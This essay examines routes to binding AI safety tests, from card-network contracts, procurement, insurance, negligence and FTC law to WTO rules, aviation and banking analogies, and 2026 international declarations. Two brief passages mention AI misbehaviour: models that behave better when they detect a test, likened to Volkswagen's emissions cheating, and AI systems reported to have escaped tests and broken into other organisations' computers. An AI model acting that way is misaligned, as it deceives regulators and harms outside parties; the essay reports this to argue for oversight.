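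That month, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argued that governments should have to test the most advanced models before release, "under the rule of law". Internal tests and independent assessments would continue, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. Governments would set the safety standards and prepare legal powers in advance, from demanding information or further tests up to limiting computing power. Microsoft also wants countries to agree on compatible test specifications and evaluator qualifications, so that one country could accept another's results.

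Microsoft has commercial reasons both to support and to oppose mandatory tests for what it calls "frontier-defining" models. The tests would fall on the most advanced developers, which in late 2026 were mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But Microsoft also sells access to other companies' models and would lose money if tests delayed them. Its proposal weakens the expertise argument for self-regulation, since governments would build on methods that industry has already developed but make the final decision themselves. Brokers similarly help write FINRA's rules, which are still compulsory.

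Capacity is a harder problem for supporters of mandatory testing. If Congress required an institute as small as CAISSI to test every frontier model before release, the institute would either delay launches for months or approve them after a superficial look. It would also have no agreed standard to test against. Microsoft wants governments to invest in staff, secure facilities and the science of testing, but building these up would take time even if Congress approved the money immediately. Meanwhile, voluntary tests could provide some of the missing experience, especially if companies published their methods and failures. A law could require companies to publish these well before the government was ready to run the tests itself.

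## Pressure from buyers, insurers and courts

A voluntary AI authority could not fine a developer that never joined, but customers can refuse to buy from that developer. Shops that accept payment cards face similar pressure. Few legislatures require them to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), a private standard on protecting card data, but they must agree to it by contract when they sign up to take cards.

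### How the card security standard reaches a shop

The PCI Security Standards Council writes PCI DSS but leaves fines to the card networks, such as Visa and Mastercard (PCI Security Standards Council 2012). The networks have no contracts with shops. *Paymentech v. Landry's*, a US appeals court opinion (Duncan 2023), explains that they instead contract with acquiring banks, which process payments for shops. The networks' rules require both banks and shops to follow the standard, and the banks include those rules in their own contracts with shops.

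Banks must also protect card data, but Mastercard lets them follow ISO/IEC 27001, the international information security standard, instead of PCI DSS. A contract can therefore bind a bank to an ISO standard that no government has imposed on it.

The acquiring bank must check that its shops comply and can face financial charges if they don't. The table shows the scale of charges in the February 2025 edition of Mastercard's *SPME Manual*.

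| Shop's Mastercard transactions per year | Proof of compliance | Maximum charge per violation, first to fourth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| More than 6 million | Annual assessment by an approved assessor | $25,000, rising to $200,000 |
| 1 to 6 million | Annual questionnaire, in some cases with an approved assessor | $25,000, rising to $200,000 |
| 20,000 to 1 million, online | Annual questionnaire | $10,000, rising to $80,000 |
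| Fewer | None owed to Mastercard, though the shop must still comply | None listed |

Visa also charges the bank. Visa's *Account information security program and PCI* requires the bank to pay and forbids it from telling the shop that Visa imposed the charge on the shop. Banks pass the pressure on to shops in other ways. *PCI non-compliance fees*, a guide from the payment company Stripe, describes a monthly fee that banks charge shops that have not proved their compliance. In the worst case, a shop can lose the right to take cards.

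These charges are small compared with the bill after a data breach. Between May 2014 and December 2015, hackers stole card data from Landry's, an American restaurant, hotel and casino company, and exposed about 180,000 cards. Investigators blamed violations of PCI DSS, including a shared administrator password. Visa and Mastercard charged Landry's bank, JPMorgan Chase, about $20 million to compensate the banks that had issued the cards. Chase sued Landry's for the money and won.

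Landry's wanted a court to decide whether it had broken the standard. The appeals court held that Landry's had agreed by contract to leave that decision to the networks. Landry's could not recover the money from the networks either, because it was paying its own debt to Chase.

However, the wording of each contract matters. Manatt's *Retailer Wins Lawsuit Against Its Merchant Processor* describes a similar dispute between Spec's, a Texas drinks retailer, and the payment processor First Data. The courts found that Spec's contract did not make it liable for the networks' charges, and that First Data had broken the contract by seizing Spec's money to cover them.

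Even this system may work poorly day to day. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (2025) argues that the standard is weakly enforced and that compliance is low. It relies on industry estimates that penalties range from $5,000 to $100,000 a month, although Mastercard's own penalty scale is public.

Card networks have two advantages that most AI buyers lack. Few shops can do without cards, and many of the losses from a breach fall on the network's member banks, which can insist on strict rules. The nearest equivalent in AI may be the large cloud companies that sell other developers' models. Amazon, Google or Microsoft could refuse to list a model until it had gone through a named safety test. But they would lose sales, and all three have invested in leading developers.

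### What buyers of AI ask for

Corporate buyers mostly ask for evidence of good management. The Linux Foundation said in June 2026 that companies were requiring evidence of trustworthy AI in contracts and when vetting suppliers. CEPA calls ISO/IEC 42001 "AI's first global trust mark" because it reassures nervous corporate customers. But the certificate does not commit a developer to any particular test, so CEPA goes too far in concluding that the market is already deciding what counts as safe.

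The US federal government is a large enough customer to ask for more, but its 2026 purchasing rules have concentrated on other matters. In March the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, published a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that would have made contractors responsible for the companies that supply their AI. *GSA’s New AI Clause*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to certify that its AI supplier complied with the whole clause, even though the company could not negotiate the terms on which it bought access to the model. It would have had little power over its supplier, unlike card networks, which impose duties on banks and shops that depend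 on them.

The draft would also have given the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI system for any lawful purpose, whatever the developer's terms said. According to Baker Botts, this would have overridden vendors' safety policies. A powerful buyer can therefore weaken a developer's safety rules as well as add to them.

Industry objected, and in June GSA published a version limited to safeguarding data in large language models (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The changes include protection for trade secrets and a chance for contractors to fix a breach before the government ends the contract (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA issued the clause around 1 October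 without waiting for formal rulemaking. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gives 19 October as the effective date.

The Pentagon issued its own guidance that month. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the guidance supports President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI. Data protection and political neutrality have little to do with testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, but an agency could use the same kind of clause to require a named safety test once a suitable standard exists.

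State governments could do this too. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) describes procurement as the first line of defence for responsible AI in the public sector. But a single state is a small customer for a frontier developer, so several would probably have to ask for the same test.

### What insurers can do

An insurer can charge companies less if they meet a standard. Suppose it expects a software company without a certificate to face a $10 million claim once in 50 years, and a company with one to face it once in 100 years. The expected cost is $200,000 a year for the first company and $100,000 for the second. If the insurer passes on the saving, a certificate that costs $60,000 a year leaves the company $40,000 a year better off. The insurer can also refuse to cover companies without a certificate.

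American fire insurers set a precedent when they helped pay for the early work of Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in the 1890s. But they had many fires to learn from, while AI insurers have much less claims history and may not know whether a certificate halves the risk or leaves it unchanged.

People who sell AI insurance tend to be optimistic about standards. Karthik Ramakrishnan runs Armilla AI, an AI insurance company that helped found the Appia Foundation. In the foundation's launch announcement, he said that AI systems become more insurable as it gets easier to assess them against "credible, shared criteria". This is plausible, but Armilla would benefit from cheaper assessments and more demand for cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, has a similar interest. In 2025 it launched a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1,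 and linked insurance to audits against it. The standard is aimed mainly at businesses that sell or use agents.

Other insurers have prepared to avoid the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for the industry, to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. An exclusion gives a company no reason to run a common test unless the insurer offers to restore cover for companies that run it.

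The largest AI risks may be uninsurable at any reasonable price. In the 1950s, private insurers would cover only part of the possible damage from a nuclear accident, so the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the industry's liability and promised public money on top of private cover. An AI developer might likewise be only partly insured, and its insurer would then have little reason to demand tests for catastrophic risks it did not cover.

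### Standards as evidence of reasonable care

Someone harmed by an AI system might sue the developer for negligence. They generally have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the harm. American courts often accept standards and common industry practice as evidence of what counts as reasonable care. A developer that followed them has a stronger defense than one that ignored them, but neither fact usually decides the case.

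The best-known example is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about two tugs that lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios and had missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held these owners liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

If most frontier developers ran the tests in ISO/IEC 42119-8, a developer that skipped them would have to explain why in a negligence case. A developer that ran them could still lose if it knew they were no longer adequate for its new model. Negligence law has an advantage over a fixed rule here because the duty of care can become stricter before a committee revises the standard. Until such a standard is finished, claimants have to rely on what other developers do and on the company's own safety framework.

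Standards bodies can be sued too. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the association for a man who had contracted HIV from a transfusion in 1984. The association set standards for blood banks and had not recommended a test that might have excluded the infected donor. An organisation that wrote safety tests for AI might therefore face similar claims if it left out an important one.

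Negligence claims are slow and come after the harm. A claimant would need the developer's test records and would have to show that better testing would have prevented the injury. Proving this is especially hard if a criminal misused the model, because the developer can argue that the criminal was the real cause.

### False claims to follow a standard

Consumer protection law can be enforced before anyone is hurt. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can take action against deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A company therefore may not falsely advertise that it follows a standard, even if it is free to ignore that standard.

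In 2016 Henry Schein Practice Solutions, which sold software to dentists, paid $250,000 to settle FTC allegations that it had falsely advertised industry-standard encryption. The FTC said the software used a weaker method than the one NIST recommended. The FTC has also acted against certifiers. TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals for websites, told the public that it rechecked its clients every year. In 2014 the FTC alleged that it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000.

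These were small sums, and the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. But a settlement typically puts the company under a 20-year order, and each violation of that order can cost it more than $50,000. If a frontier developer advertised that it allowed 100 tries in every hacking test but allowed only ten, the FTC could build a deception case. As under California's SB 53, vaguer wording would protect the developer, and the FTC would have no deception case against a developer that made no claim.

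The FTC's current inquiry into AI companies could show how far this power extends. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* links the agency's demands to growing public concern about frontier models. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency sent the demands on 14 October. Each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency also asked for marketing materials, which would let it compare the companies' public claims with their conduct.

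Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC demanded the testimony on 26 October. Anthropic was pitching its share offering to investors that day, and it has said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models. An investigation can therefore put pressure on a company long before any ruling. The demands seek evidence and do not accuse either company of breaking the law. Nothing in the reports suggests that the FTC is examining claims about a particular technical standard.

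### Do voluntary certificates change conduct?

Buyers and insurers who rely on certificates assume that certification makes companies behave better. The best evidence on this comes from ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001.

Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), studied 3,709 American facilities subject to air pollution rules, 151 of which had ISO 14001 certificates by December 2001. They measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each facility spent out of compliance with the rules.

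Well-run companies may be more likely to seek a certificate, so simply comparing certified and uncertified facilities could mislead. Potoski and Prakash therefore estimated how likely each facility was to join, using its size, past compliance, inspections and other characteristics. They then estimated the effect of certification while adjusting for unmeasured reasons for joining. Certification reduced the time facilities spent out of compliance by about seven percentage points, or 25 days a year.

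The gap between the two groups' averages was much smaller, at 1.1 percentage points (11.4% of the time for certified facilities and 12.5% for the others). (These figures are hard to reconcile with the 11.4% average the study gives for the whole sample.) Most of the estimated benefit therefore depends on the statistical adjustment, which relies partly on the assumption that a plant's emissions affect its compliance only by changing how likely it is to seek a certificate. Potoski and Prakash argue that the rules mostly govern equipment and reporting, not the amount of pollution, and that their result does not depend on this assumption. But a plant that pollutes more might also find the rules harder to follow.

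Facilities that had always obeyed the rules and those that had never obeyed them were the least likely to join. A voluntary standard may therefore do most for companies with mixed records and miss the worst offenders, which matters a great deal if one careless AI developer could cause a disaster.

In a later book, Prakash and Potoski reported that ISO 14001 members also polluted less on average. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, whose members originally assessed themselves, had poor results. Potoski and Prakash suspect that outside audits stopped ISO 14001 members from shirking, but they do not claim that the standard would work as well with weaker laws behind it. The plants in their study faced government inspectors and possible fines, while a frontier developer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not have to comply with any agreed limit on dangerous capabilities.

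### When the victims are not customers

Customers pay mainly for their own protection. A hospital that buys a note-taking tool wants accurate notes and secure patient records, but it gains little from proof that the underlying model cannot help a stranger make a biological weapon.

Suppose a $1 million test would cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. The test would prevent $5 million of expected damage, five times its cost. But if the developer's customers would suffer only 2% of that damage, the test is worth $100,000 to them, so they have no financial reason to pay for it. A model that a company uses only for its own research has no customers to ask for the test.

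Negligence law partly fills this gap by letting strangers sue. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so a $10 billion disaster and a $100 billion one may cost a developer the same if either would bankrupt it. Its insurer also pays no more than the policy limit. The FTC's power over deception does little to help, since a company can sell a product that endangers other people while describing it honestly.

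Card networks dealt with a smaller version of this problem by making a careless shop's bank compensate the banks that had to replace compromised cards. All of these banks had agreed to the networks' rules. The possible victims of a biological or cyber attack have no contract with the AI developer, so they cannot use one to require a safety test, and they cannot threaten to take their business elsewhere.

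## Trade rules and intergovernmental bodies

People who have no contract with an AI developer usually depend on a government to protect them, and governments have trouble enforcing their rules abroad. Some governments try to align their rules with those of other countries, or use access to their own markets to influence foreign firms and regulators. The WTO's rules on technical barriers to trade are the most general example of alignment. They exist because a country that requires its own product test makes foreign goods more expensive to sell there, sometimes deliberately.

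### When trade law requires an international standard

Under Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that regulates a product must base its regulation on the relevant international standard, if one exists or is nearly finished. It can depart from the standard only if following it would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate objective. Under Article 2.5, if a regulation follows the standard closely and protects health, safety, the environment or national security, or prevents deception, WTO judges presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though a complaining country can try to prove otherwise.

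The leading case on Article 2.4 is *EC – Sardines* (2002). A European regulation allowed only one species of fish, found mainly in European waters, to be sold as preserved sardines. Peru, which exports a related species, cited a standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, an international food standards body. The Codex standard let sellers call other species sardines if the label added, for example, the country of origin. The WTO's Appellate Body held that a regulation is not based on a standard it contradicts. Peru also had to prove that the Codex standard would be effective and appropriate in Europe, and it succeeded. The EU changed its rule in 2003.

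If ISO finished a standard for testing the AI in household robots and a country then adopted a different test, a country that exports robots could bring a case like Peru's. The exporting country would have to show that ISO's test would achieve the importing country's aims. The importing country could reply that the robots had changed since ISO wrote the standard, or that it wanted more safety than the standard offered, since WTO members may choose their own level of protection.

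Article 2.4 applies only to governments that decide to regulate. A country that leaves AI testing voluntary does not break the agreement, even if ISO has published standards for it. Trade law can therefore make national test rules more similar once they exist, but it does not oblige any government to adopt such rules.

### Which standards bodies count

*US – Tuna II* (2012) concerned the "dolphin-safe" label on tins of tuna. Mexico wanted the United States to base the label on a definition adopted by the parties to a regional dolphin conservation agreement. The Appellate Body held that an international standards body must be open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members. The dolphin agreement did not qualify because new countries needed an invitation to join.

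ISO and IEC should meet this requirement. The international network of AI institutes probably would not, because it has ten members and no open right to join. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning probably would not either. A small group can work faster, but its tests would gain this status in trade law only if an open body such as ISO adopted them. A Technical Specification from SC 42, such as ISO/IEC 42119-8, might count even though it needs less support than a full standard, because the Appellate Body held in the sardines case that an international standard does not have to rest on consensus.

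In the tuna case, American shops could legally sell tuna without the dolphin-safe label, but the Appellate Body still treated the labelling rules as a technical regulation because sellers had no other lawful way to make a claim about dolphin safety. A government that reserved the words "safety-tested" for AI products that had passed its own test might therefore face the same duties as one that made the test compulsory.

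### Models supplied over the internet

The agreement on technical barriers covers goods. A car or medical scanner with AI inside it is a good, but a Brazilian bank that sends questions to a model on an American server is probably buying a service. The WTO's separate agreement on services has a weaker rule. A government must not use technical standards to undermine its commitments in sectors it has agreed to open, and WTO judges take account of any international standards it applies, but it has no general duty to use those standards. WTO members have never settled whether downloaded software, which would include a model's weights, is a good or a service.

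The EU notified other WTO members of its draft AI Act in 2021 under the agreement on goods. Notifying them was a sensible precaution because much of the Act is based on product safety rules, but it does not show that the agreement covers every model the Act regulates.

A country that won a case on AI testing might also struggle to enforce the ruling. The WTO's Appellate Body has not had enough members to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments. A losing government can therefore block a ruling by appealing it. The EU, China and others have set up a substitute appeals process among themselves, which the United States has not joined.

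### Mutual recognition agreements

Under a mutual recognition agreement, countries accept each other's test results or certificates but can keep different rules. For example, a German laboratory might test a radio against American requirements, and the American regulator would accept its report, so the manufacturer would not need a second test in the United States.

For common safety testing to work across borders, regulators have to trust each other's testers, and that can take decades. The EU and the United States signed an agreement in 1998 that covered six areas, including medicines and electrical safety. The part on electrical safety failed because the American workplace safety agency insisted on approving European laboratories itself. The two sides began to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories only in 2017, and the US Food and Drug Administration took until July 2019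 to approve the inspectorates of all 28 countries then in the EU.

Security testing of computer products is a closer precedent for AI. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, about 30 countries accept one another's certificates for products such as firewalls and smart cards. Their laboratories test products against criteria that ISO and IEC also publish as ISO/IEC 15408. But since 2014 the arrangement has generally not required members to accept certificates based on the more demanding levels of testing. For those tests, governments often prefer their own laboratories or those of close allies.

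Governments would probably be at least as cautious about AI. A country might accept a foreign laboratory's report on whether a model refuses harmful requests in Korean, yet insist on running its own test of whether the model helps with biological weapons. Governments would also need test methods that give the same result in different countries. Singapore and South Korea did not always get the same result when they tested the same model. When the AI institutes founded their network in 2024, they planned to share results "as appropriate" but did not promise to accept each other's.

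### How other international bodies reach private firms

International rules in aviation, shipping, banking and car manufacturing do affect private companies, usually because somebody can refuse them something they need.

| Industry | Source of the rules | Who checks the firm | What the firm can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Its national aviation authority | New routes and landing rights abroad |
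| Shipping | International Maritime Organization (IMO) | The ship's flag state, then inspectors in port | Time in port, and eventually entry to ports |
| Banking | Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Its national supervisor | Easy dealings with foreign banks |
| Vehicles | UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) | An approval authority in a participating country | One approval that is valid in many markets |

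The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, adopts safety standards under a 1944 treaty, the Chicago Convention. Each country then writes the standards into its own law and licenses its airlines, pilots and aircraft. A government that cannot meet a standard must tell ICAO how its own rules differ. Other countries have to accept a country's certificates only if that country's requirements meet the international minimum.

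ICAO audits national authorities, and some governments also make their own checks. In early 2015 an ICAO audit found serious weaknesses in how Thailand licensed its airlines. Japan and South Korea soon stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and ICAO published a warning in June. In December the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) downgraded Thailand's rating, which barred Thai airlines from starting new services to the United States. The restriction applied to all Thai airlines, however careful, so each had a reason to want a better regulator. Thailand set up a new aviation authority and re-examined its airlines. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's rating until April 2025.

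States agree shipping treaties on matters such as fire safety and pollution through the International Maritime Organization (IMO), another UN agency. The country whose flag a ship flies must inspect and certify it, often through a private inspection company. Shipowners can choose their flag, and a small country that earns fees from registering ships may be tempted to enforce the rules leniently.

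Inspections in port make up for some of this. An inspector in Rotterdam can board a Liberian ship, check its certificates and equipment, and detain it if it is unsafe. Ships from countries that never joined a treaty get no better treatment, so a ship cannot avoid inspection by changing flags. European countries, Canada and others pool their results under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding and rank flags by how often their ships are detained. A ship with a badly ranked flag is inspected more often, and repeated detentions can get it banned from the region's ports.

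The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989, writes recommendations for combating money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It is not based on a treaty. Its members and partner organisations review each country's laws and how well they work, and FATF publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Countries on its "grey list" have agreed to fix their problems under closer monitoring. FATF calls on other countries to take countermeasures against the worst cases, such as North Korea.

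A foreign bank may respond to a grey listing by asking more questions, charging more or closing accounts. Banks in the listed country then lose business even if they have done nothing wrong, which gives them a reason to press their government for reform. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper, estimated that grey listing reduced foreign capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of the country's GDP. This is a large effect for a list with no legal force, though listed countries often have other problems that deter investors.

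**Vehicles.** Under a 1958 agreement that UNECE administers, a carmaker can have a new model tested and approved in one participating country. Other countries that apply the same UN regulation must then accept the approval. In December 2021, for example, the German authority used a UN regulation adopted the year before to approve a Mercedes system that drives the car in slow motorway traffic. If a country finds that approved cars do not match their approval, it can stop their sale until the approving country fixes the problem.

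The United States and China are not parties to the 1958 agreement. American carmakers certify their own cars at home, but that certification does not count in Europe, so they apply to a European authority for approval of the cars they want to sell there. Without that approval, a car generally cannot be sold or get number plates.

Relying on another country's approval can also spread mistakes. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them. European authorities approved the cars and accepted one another's approvals. American regulators exposed the cheating in 2015, after researchers had measured emissions on the road. AI models that behave better when they detect signs of a test could mislead regulators in a similar way, even if no one designed them to.

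### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system for AI modelled on those used in aviation, shipping and banking. States would set up an International AI Organization to write minimum standards for how governments oversee AI developers. It would certify countries, which would remain responsible for licensing and inspecting their own companies. Participating countries would ban imports of goods that contain AI from an uncertified country or whose supply chains used such AI. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.

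If a country lost its certificate because its regulator never checked companies' safety tests, a developer there could lose foreign customers even if its own tests were excellent. Like the Thai airlines, the developer would have a reason to ask its government for stricter supervision. The international body would examine the national regulator's laws, staff and inspection records, so it would not need to test every model or read every company's secrets. Governments may find this easier to accept than foreign inspectors inside their leading AI companies.

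A ban on AI from uncertified countries would resemble one that the United States has applied to shrimp since the 1990s, which covers imports from countries it has not certified as protecting sea turtles from trawlers' nets. In *US – Shrimp* (1998), the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim but found that the United States had applied the ban unfairly. American officials had demanded essentially the same programme as their own, had negotiated seriously with only some countries, and had excluded shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if the country had no certificate. The United States made its rules more flexible, and the Appellate Body upheld them in 2001. A ban on uncertified AI might therefore survive a legal challenge, but governments would probably have to give a careful developer in an uncertified country another way to show that its AI meets the safety standards.

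Tracing AI through a supply chain would be much harder than checking a fishing net. A foreign company might use an uncertified model to design a pump or write its accounts, and nothing in the finished pump would show it. Governments could avoid most of this problem by starting with products that contain a model and direct access to models, but covering less trade would weaken the plan.

A certificate for a country could also give false comfort. The FAA was one of the world's most respected aviation regulators when it approved Boeing's 737 MAX, but it had left much of the checking to Boeing's own staff. Other countries relied on its approval, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Auditors would have to examine how a national AI regulator deals with individual companies, as well as the country's laws. FATF learned a similar lesson, and since 2013 its reviews have assessed whether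 countries' measures work in practice.

Many governments have little for an auditor to examine yet. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led an assessment of 24 countries, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the 2023 proposal. Most of the countries had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment used public information up to 31 August 2026, so it may have missed confidential work. Its contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei. Qiao and colleagues recommend that countries coordinate their evaluations and their checks on safety commitments. A certification system would also need this coordination.

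The most serious objection is that nobody could make the United States or China join, and a group of smaller countries that banned both countries' AI would lose access to the best models. FATF also began with a small group and later drew in most of the world, as supporters can point out, but its founders included the largest financial centres, and other countries needed access to their banks. An AI group would have similar power only if it included the countries where the leading developers and their main customers are.

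### The network of AI institutes

Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States already cooperate on testing through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding mission statement (2024) describes the members as technical organisations and sets four priorities: research, testing, guidance, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The network planned to build common practices for testing advanced AI, but the statement gives it no power over companies or members.

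In December 2025 the network's members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits the word "safety", which the American institute had dropped from its own name six months earlier. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflected the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain also became the network's coordinator.

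The United States helped found the network and has since described its purpose there in more national terms. NIST said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the American centre took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and it promised to keep advocating for US interests. This may help keep the country involved, but it makes agreement with China on tests less likely there.

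The name change probably matters less than the limits of the network's work. In 2024 the members hoped to develop shared approaches to interpreting tests. The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* notes that the network's first guidance does not cover how to interpret results or build new evaluations. Two institutes could follow the guidance, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model was dangerous. At San Diego, members agreed that evaluators should test complete AI systems as well as the models inside them, but AISI reported that they had not settled how to do so. The members plan to work on agents next.

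*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* suggested in 2024 that the institutes should work in three groups of countries. The first, made up of the Western governments and Asian partners that signed a declaration at the Seoul summit, would move quickly and could set danger thresholds, but would have little legitimacy elsewhere. The second would include the United States and China and would suit standards that build trust, such as incident response plans. The third, SC 42, would be slower but more legitimate because of its broad membership, and could handle subjects such as methods for understanding how models work internally.

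This is a reasonable division of labour, but it gives the most contested subject to a closed group. If the Seoul signatories agreed on a threshold, WTO law would not require countries outside the group to use it, and companies there would have no reason to respect it unless they wanted to sell in the signatories' markets.

### Statements and reporting frameworks

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a reporting framework for companies that develop advanced AI. It grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct in 2023. Since February 2025, companies have been able to answer a common set of questions about how they identify risks, test models, handle incidents and govern themselves, and the OECD publishes their answers. About 20 organisations had responded by spring 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

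The OECD's reporting framework asks companies the same questions, which makes them easier to compare, but the OECD does not test the models or verify the answers. Companies can also decline to take part without penalty. The framework could become more useful if a government or a large customer required a completed report, because companies would then be giving their answers to someone who could act on them.

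In September 2026, after AI systems had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers, world leaders and ministers called on companies to include mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation in their safety protocols. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of Finland, 2026) also asked governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crossed agreed capability thresholds.

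The Finnish president's office published the call on 21 September with signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The next day, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The call therefore came largely from countries where frontier developers want to sell their models, while most of those developers are based in the United States and China. The call was a political statement, so "mandatory" testing would still need a law in each country.

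Britain, France and Japan signed the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November, along with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Google, Meta, Amazon or xAI. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, supported by common technical standards. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold red-teaming protocols and test tools.

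The signatories also promised "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". This is close to a promise to obey a common test, but it has little effect until the authorities recognise one. In the section for developers, they made a softer commitment to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice. They made a firmer promise to build ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the agreement lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

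Britain and Norway followed with a smaller agreement on 12 November. Under their letter of intent, Norway's national AI hub will seek to work more closely with Britain's AI Security Institute on testing models, and the two governments will coordinate more closely on international standards. The letter is not binding, according to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026), but the two governments intend to sign a more specific memorandum. Such agreements can give a small country access to expertise it could not easily build alone.

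Wider forums include more of the countries that matter, but their members find it harder to agree. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Roberto Viola of the European Commission called it the first meeting of all UN members dedicated to the subject (European Union, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20. The G20 includes the United States, China and India, which all stayed out of the September call. But the G20 works by consensus and its declarations have no legal force, so Burnham would need all three to agree and then change their own rules.

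### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have chosen to talk mainly about incidents. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials told Chow that the talks could also give Washington useful insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. This gives the United States a good reason to attend, but it might make Chinese officials reluctant to share much.

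The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. The two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes mistrust, competition and accusations of AI theft as obstacles. Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington without reaching a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

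On 26 September, both governments confirmed the plan for an incident channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) noted that the one-page statement from China's foreign ministry gave few details. The two sides also scheduled another AI dialogue for November. An incident channel needs much less agreement than a common test. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, officials could use the channel to explain that it was an accident, even if the two governments had not agreed on how the company should test its agents.

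The leaders were further apart on rules when they met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That understanding concerns armed forces and does not require private developers to test their systems.

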